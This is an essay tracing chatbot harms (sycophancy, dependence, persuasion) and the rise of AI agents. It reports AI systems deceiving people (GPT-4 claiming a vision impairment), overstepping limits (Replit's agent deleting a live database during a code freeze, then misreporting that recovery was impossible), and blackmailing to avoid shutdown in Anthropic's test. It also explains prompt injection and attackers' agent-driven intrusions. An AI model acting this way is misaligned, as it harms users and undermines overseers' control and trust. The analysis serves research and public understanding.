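The AI Act's drafters wanted people to know when they were talking to a machine. Everyone who tried Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 knew this, but the chatbot still unsettled many of them. Microsoft had connected an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine and invited testers to ask it questions. When one tester asked for showtimes for the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the tester had behaved badly. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that he was a threat. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

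Microsoft blamed the messages on long conversations, which it said could confuse the model, and limited each conversation to five exchanges. Sceptics of language models thought the chatbot was imitating its training text, which includes plenty of science fiction and many angry forum threads. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had studied how people might use pure predictors safely, collected the threats and called the chatbot plainly misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its makers did not want. These readings are compatible, since a system can produce threats by imitation and still be outside its makers' control.

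Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He worried that the models would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts, and might later carry out such acts themselves. Bing was poor evidence for the worry about influence, because its declarations of love put him off. The episode made it seem that a chatbot's dangerous speech would be strange enough for anyone to notice, but most of the evidence since then concerns speech that people like.

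### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can develop without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning favours responses that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

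Suppose there are only two signals, one for quality (r₁) and one for user approval (r₂), and that approval has a weight of w:

R = (1 − w)r₁ + w·r₂

A user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell a gadget that nobody has ordered yet. The model writes a frank answer and an enthusiastic one, which receive these invented scores:

| | Frank answer | Enthusiastic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.6 |
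| User approval | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total reward if w = 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Total reward if w = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The enthusiastic answer scores higher once approval counts for more than 40 percent of the total, even though its quality hasn't improved and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people. Because the software repeats this comparison over many prompts, a modest change in how much approval counts can alter how the model responds to everyone.

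OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. An update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

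OpenAI's checks had failed to catch the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. A trial that measures whether people like a model is badly suited to detecting that the model pleases them too much.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user". The question-answering framing brings to mind this kind of danger, in which a bad person asks and the model answers. It leaves out the ordinary person who asks for advice and gets reckless encouragement. The tests may also simply have been out of date, as OpenAI explained that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

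OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Whether or not "goals" is the right word, OpenAI had trained the model to behave in a way its own rules discouraged.

The April update was an extreme case of a common tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceptive or illegal actions. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair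 it.

Even without the thumbs-up signal, developers would still be under pressure to build chatbots that agree with users, because customers also choose between products. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

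### Companionship and dependence

Using a chatbot for company is now common, especially among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Thirty-three percent had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too.

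Adults report similar habits. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 percent of American internet users make significant emotional or social use of AI. These figures measure use, which may be occasional and harmless. In a British sample, 33 percent had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily.

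That sample comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, who tested cause directly by controlling how warm a chatbot was. They found a pattern v in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added it in different amounts:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state as it writes, and λ ranges from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to different values of λ and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

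At first, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade with the enjoyment. People with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern in weekly ratings is what early dependence would look like, but it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

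Attachment was strongest at a λ of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.3, and that models had been getting warmer each year. They point out that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. The warm versions also moved people's view of the chatbot from "tool" towards "friend" by about 14 points.

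None of this measurably changed participants' emotional or social health on average. At the end of the month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But a comparison with people who had talked to the model only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little, not that the personal ones did harm. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups being compared.

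It is harder to judge whether heavy use does harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run jointly with OpenAI. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the trial randomised the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how long they talked, so people who were having a bad month may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. And the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

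A better way to find out how chatbots affect their existing users is to take the chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, chosen at random, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

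Of the participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. So even question answering may do a small social harm by replacing the conversations in which people used to ask for help. Participants knew that they had given up AI, though, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The one-day comparison group reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

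Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of similar size from a different cause. In their three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot had made them feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did, and talking to it took less effort.

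Other results are neutral or favourable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, cite others in which chatbots eased depression and anxiety. Those chatbots followed clinician-written scripts, so the benefit may not carry over to a general language model.

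Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Many found them easier to reach and less intimidating than a therapist, which is an advantage where therapists are scarce or expensive. But participants mistook the chatbots' apparent empathy for accountability, and wrongly believed that the health privacy law that therapists must follow also covered what they typed.

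### Users in crisis

Average effects can hide severe harm to a few people. Researchers cannot ethically expose people at risk of suicide to a chatbot that might harm them, so the evidence about this group comes from company records and court cases.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of serious trouble in a given week:

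- possible planning or intention of suicide: 0.15 percent of users
- heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15 percent
- possible psychosis or mania: 0.07 percent

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in the spring, and 0.15 percent of them would be 750,000 people. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people. The figure therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal.

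The figures are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. If 1,000 users in a million are in danger, a detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 900 users who are in danger and 999 who are not, so more than half of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its estimates might change materially.

The figures show how often ChatGPT's response could matter a great deal. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and they judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. This large improvement also means that many of GPT-4o's answers were avoidably bad. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the right answer isn't always obvious.

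Several families say that a chatbot's bad answers contributed to a death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. One of those concerned 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) write in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* that a chatbot had reportedly given him instructions for a method of suicide while offering to help however it could.

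OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement left open whether a chatbot's words are speech or a product whose maker is liable for defects. As of early 2026, none of the suits against OpenAI had reached a verdict.

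A record of someone's conversations can show that a company's safeguards failed, even though it can't show what the person would have done without those conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the things it needed to fix. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which the danger built up over many exchanges, with no single response that a filter would catch, so a company that tests one question and answer at a time will miss it.

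### Changing people's minds

Researchers have also tested Roose's worry about influence on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on opinions by as much as 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. These are relative increases, so a 51 percent increase would raise a 6-point shift in opinion to about 9 points.

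Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model, both of which people had feared, made comparatively little difference. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model, so controlling the largest models offers weak protection.

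Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that lies were not more compelling than the truth. The most persuasive models offered the most information, and a model that has to keep supplying facts eventually runs short of accurate ones. As with sycophancy, the developers had pushed for an effect on the listener, and a quality they hadn't protected, here accuracy, got worse.

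*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a related experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The scale measured how strongly people preferred a candidate, and most of these voters would still have voted the same way.

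Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). It could be larger because people would be less guarded, or smaller because a campaign can't pay voters to spend six minutes talking to its chatbot.

People act on chatbots' advice in their private lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants reported following a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites one in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. The quality of the reasons mattered to them, but a fluent model can usually supply a reason that sounds good.

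### Manipulation without a plan

The oracle theorists had warned that a machine pursuing a goal, such as a higher score or its own release, might manipulate people through its answers. The evidence from chatbots can be explained without such a goal. The sycophancy of April 2025 came from users' ratings and from a company's decision to release a model that users liked. In the political experiments, the researchers had told the models to persuade.

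The prediction held in one important respect. Armstrong and O'Rorke had argued that rewarding a system according to how people react to its answers gives it an incentive to shape those reactions, and a thumbs-up button rewards a system in this way. Their remedy was to score only answers that nobody had read, which doesn't work for a company that wants to know whether its readers are satisfied. These studies don't support the more dramatic part of the prediction, that a system would scheme for more control, but none of them tested for it. Drexler's 2019 forecast fits the evidence best. He expected few systems to have grand aims of their own, but thought competition might favour systems whose messages were appealing in harmful ways.

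One episode resembles an oracle winning over its keepers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to the older model's manner protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about.

People who studied conversation had foreseen emotional reliance much earlier. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote ten years later that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people. The psychologist Sherry Turkle warned in *Alone Together* (2011) that people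 might come to prefer machines because friendship requires much more of them. Weidinger and colleagues included excessive trust in human-like chatbots in their list of risks in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

These writers, like people who held the question-answering view, pictured a machine that only talks. They reached a different judgment because they paid attention to the user. In the question-answering view, the user is a safeguard who reads the answer and then decides what to do. But a conversation that flatters, comforts or persuades can change that decision, and a person in crisis may be unable to act as a safeguard.

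## How chatbots were turned into agents

A conversation with a chatbot, however strongly it influences someone, changes nothing outside the chat until that person acts. In early 2023, when most people had yet to try a chatbot, developers were already removing the need for a person to act. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, outside testers had given the model an email account, a debit card and the goal of acquiring resources and copying itself.

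### GPT-4 in a loop

The testers worked for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. A model that only returns text can't rent a server or hire anyone, so ARC put GPT-4 inside what OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* calls a "read-execute-print loop". This scaffold, much like those of later agents, kept a record that began with the goal and the available tools. It added each command and result to the record and gave the model the whole record at every cycle.

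If cₜ is the record after t cycles, mₜ is the model's output and rₜ is the result that the tool returns, then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + mₜ + rₜ

where the plus signs mean joining pieces of text. The model remembers a task only through this record, so anything a tool returns can affect every later step.

ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI cautioned that ARC had not trained the model for these tasks or tested the final version, which could handle longer inputs.

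In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The log, which ARC Evals later published in *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the agent look much less independent. The prompt included an instruction to hire a human. No browsing tool existed yet, so a researcher typed and clicked for the model. When the model proposed handing a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The CAPTCHA then expired before the agent could submit the answer. But nobody told the model to lie. It wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and then made up the excuse.

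GPT-4 did better on a shorter task. Another tester connected it to tools for searching scientific literature, looking up molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a leukemia drug, GPT-4 found similar chemicals for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had insisted on a university address. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same steps to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

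ARC's evaluators repeated the self-copying tests more systematically in 2023. They built four agents, which could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023). So the judgment that language models couldn't act independently in the world was right in 2023, and it came from testing them as agents.

### Plugins and Auto-GPT

OpenAI announced plugins nine days after GPT-4. The company's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and enable prompt injection, in which a model reads text in a web page or file and follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. OpenAI therefore let its own browser tool fetch pages but not submit forms, and gave its tool for running code no internet access.

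The safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code tool off from the internet for safety, yet had connected ChatGPT to Zapier, a service that can perform more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Someone replied that the model was "not an agent and has no goals", so its dangers would never include taking over the world. The bare model was indeed not an agent and had no goals, but a model without goals can still send an email to the wrong person if it is connected to an email app.

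About a week later, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* blamed competition. It noted that Jan Leike, head of OpenAI's alignment team, had publicly questioned the rush to integrate language models a week before the plugins appeared. Anthropic may already have been planning the connection, since a week is a short time to build a product in response to a rival. Both companies released these products while warning that AI was dangerous.

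Meanwhile, independent programmers built their own loops. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT at the end of March. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 draw up a list of tasks, carry them out and add new ones. According to *On AutoGPT*, people streamed their attempts around the clock, and the most common trial task was "make paperclips". The task was a joking reference to the standard warning about AI agents, Bostrom's example of a machine that destroys the world to make as many paperclips as possible.

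Auto-GPT rarely achieved anything. Its documentation described it as "just an experiment" and included a request that anyone who got it to work in a real business share the results. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, but couldn't find "a single practical use case" where they did a good job. The underlying models made the same mistakes as in a chat window, but the agents kept acting on them. *Agents on the Brain*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, described agents that repeated one task endlessly or treated unfinished steps as complete, partly because they got little feedback from outside.

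### The argument that errors compound

Sceptics had a mathematical explanation for these failures. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, meaning that what happens at one doesn't change the odds at another. The probability of completing n steps without a mistake is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 1 percent error rate per step has about a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing a 200-step task without a mistake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in 2023 about the tokens in a single long answer.

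| Error rate per step | Chance of 20 steps with no error | Chance of 200 steps with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

This described the agents of 2023 well, though it slightly overestimated them. Their steps weren't independent, because a mistake went into the record and made further mistakes more likely.

When an agent checks its work, a mistake at one step can lead to a repair at a later one. If the agent mistypes a variable name and then runs the program, the error message goes into the record, and the next output is likely to be a fix. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate of p per step and fixes a share c of them before they matter, its rate of lasting mistakes falls to p(1 − c). An agent that errs at 1 percent of steps but fixes 90 percent of its mistakes will complete 200 steps without a lasting error about 82 percent of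 the time.

The formula gives the chance of making no mistakes, but most work only needs to be right at the end. The argument was therefore correct about agents that couldn't notice their mistakes, but it didn't show that language models could never handle long tasks. It remains strong for mistakes that an agent can't detect or can't undo.

### From clicking to coding

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could use an ordinary computer. The scaffold sent Claude a screenshot, Claude returned a position to click or text to type, and the scaffold carried out the action and sent a new screenshot. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it completed about 15 percent of the tasks, compared with more than 70 percent for people. During one recorded demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

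Programming suited agents better, because running code exposes many of its errors. From late 2024, developers also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check, which rewarded models for catching their own mistakes. In 2025, companies released coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. People who couldn't program began "vibe coding", describing the software they wanted and accepting most of what the agent wrote. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) was treating how much autonomy people gave Claude as a basic measure of its use, alongside task complexity and whether Claude succeeded.

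The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) is the clearest record of agents' progress at ordinary work. It has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent succeeds at a project if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's (The Decoder). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives the latest figure.

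| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In October 2025, agents could do very little freelance work. Thirteen months later, the best agent still fell short on 141 of the 240 projects, but agents had improved so much that treating the first result as a lasting limit would have been a serious mistake.

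The sceptics' formula shows how the change could be so fast. If one lasting mistake is enough to make a project fail, and each of its n steps has a small probability p of containing one, the success rate is about e^(−pn). On this formula, pn was about 3.7 in October 2025 and 0.88 in November 2026, so for projects of a given length, the rate of lasting mistakes had to fall only to about a quarter of its earlier level. Because errors compound, a moderate improvement in reliability can make many long tasks possible at once that were nearly impossible before. Better scaffolds probably contributed too, since the Center for AI Safety used stronger ones for the July results.

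### When the text is a command

The index measures the finished product and doesn't count damage an agent might have done along the way, some of which the agent can't repair. If one step in 10,000 is an irreversible mistake, about 2 percent of 200-step tasks will contain one. A company that runs 100 such tasks a day should expect about two irreversible mistakes a day.

When a chatbot recommends a command that would erase a folder, a careful user may notice the problem before running it. If an agent runs the command itself, the user may not find out until the folder is gone.

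Prompt injection arises from the agent loop itself, because the model receives the user's instructions and whatever the agent reads as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority, but nothing in the sequence strictly separates commands from data. Suppose a small firm has an agent that sorts its email, and a stranger sends a message that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to another address. A chatbot asked to summarise the message might produce a strange summary, but an agent with permission to send email might forward the invoices, even though the user and developer meant no harm and the model had no harmful goal. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, lists prompt injection of people's own installations of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, among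 the methods that opportunistic criminals use.

Credentials are another weak point. An agent needs passwords and access keys to do its job, and anyone who takes control of the agent can use them too. Attackers can also steal access to the model itself. In one case from the same report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

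Having a person approve each step an agent takes gives less protection than it seems to. Reading 200 requests at 30 seconds each takes an hour and forty minutes, which may be longer than the task would have taken by hand. People therefore approve requests without reading them, which makes the oversight nominal, or turn the requests off. Claude Code's setting for turning them off is called "dangerously skip permissions", a name that warns users of the risk.

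### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up this answer or lacked information about the available options. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because Lemkin would have lost the data permanently if he had believed it. Vanlightly also describes the recovery, along with a case a few days later in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

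The agent's explanation got the most attention. It wrote that it had "violated explicit instructions" and "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reported, and it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Lemkin had asked a language model to explain a disaster, and it produced the sort of explanation a remorseful employee might write, so its account isn't evidence of panic.

People disagreed about how much the AI was to blame. The Stack's coverage was less sympathetic to Lemkin, who had asked how anyone could use such a tool on a live system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

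Those repairs suggest that most of the fault lay in Replit's design, which let the agent act but relied on the kind of instruction one gives a chatbot to restrain it. The code freeze was a sentence in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Software engineers have long kept live data out of reach of people who are experimenting, because people also ignore instructions. The AI contributed to the failure by ignoring a clear order, but this ordinary precaution would have made the order unnecessary.

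### Espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code as an agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

The attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Their scaffold divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. In the report's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided which stolen data to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent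 of the tactical work.

Many security specialists doubted this. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an attack. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that the attackers could get so much more out of the models than anyone else. According to The Stack, LeCun told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

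Others accepted the outline but not the emphasis. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described a hybrid in which AI organised the work under human direction, and thought existing automation could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them.

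The sceptics had a good case. Outsiders couldn't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent, and a company that sells AI has some interest in presenting it as powerful. The figure is also less informative than it looks, because choosing a target and approving a break-in may take only a few minutes but determine whether an attack happens at all. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

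Later cases make the general claim more plausible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the methods it had described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. One group, which it linked to Russian intelligence, used agents that monitored whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Another group, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

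These examples are the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they don't represent typical misuse, and they still come mainly from the company's own records. But this time Anthropic named the malware, and two months earlier Microsoft had published a report on one of the Russian group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi. The dispute over 2025 was mostly about whether AI had replaced the hackers. By 2026 the cases showed that one person or a few people could run operations that used to need a skilled team.

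### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the steps from the company's own report:

- June: an engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets downloads a compromised developer tool. Binance replaces his computer, but the attackers have learned who his colleagues are.
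- September: another engineer, who is looking for a job, goes through interviews with a company that doesn't exist and downloads a coding test containing malware.
- 20 October: from that engineer's computer, and with the help of an AI tool that Binance uses internally, the attackers gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- 29 October: they use stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they have emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they go on to others.

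By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

AI appears twice in this story, and commentators disagreed about which appearance mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, traced the theft to the first engineer, who was trying to install a popular AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement. The headline overstates AI's role, because the advertisement led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, which programmers use to install all kinds of software. An engineer with no interest in AI could have made the same mistake.

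Ori Segal, who runs a security company called Cybore, pointed to the internal tool instead. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argued that the victim's AI was the new element. The attackers used a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but he wasn't promoting it here. His main advice was to run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine.

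Segal's account fits the known facts best. It's unclear whether the thieves could have reached the last two computers without the tool, and in any case they used the tool to get access to engineers and the stolen credentials to take the money. AI was therefore one part of a series of mostly familiar failures, but a part that few people assessing risk had considered. They had asked what an attacker could do with a model, but these attackers used a model that the victim had already installed, trusted and connected to its own systems.

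### Blackmail in a test

In these incidents, an agent either made a mistake or served someone else's purposes. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether an agent might cause harm deliberately, to avoid being replaced or to protect the goal it had been given. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and several competing models did so in about 80 percent or more. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

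The scenario was contrived, as critics said. The researchers acknowledged that they had put a threat and a secret in the same small inbox and closed off the gentler options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism, comparing research on AI scheming to the studies of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. Those studies relied too much on striking anecdotes and on describing animals as if they were people.

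The models may also have recognised the setup. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that models were playing along with an obviously fictional story. It also makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing anyone in this test, but they had also become better at noticing tests. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to notice tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

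A 96 percent blackmail rate in a scenario built to provoke blackmail refutes the claim that models trained to be polite and helpful in chat would never blackmail anyone. The rate is almost useless for estimating how often an office agent will do so. The model in the test had an email account and could send its threat, while a model with only a chat window could just have written the threat in its reply.

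### Did tools become agents for the reasons given?

Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Gwern all correctly expected people to turn question-answering machines into agents. Tallinn also predicted the method, a "trivial" master program that queries a machine for what to do next and then does it. The loop that ARC used in 2023 and Auto-GPT both worked in roughly this way.

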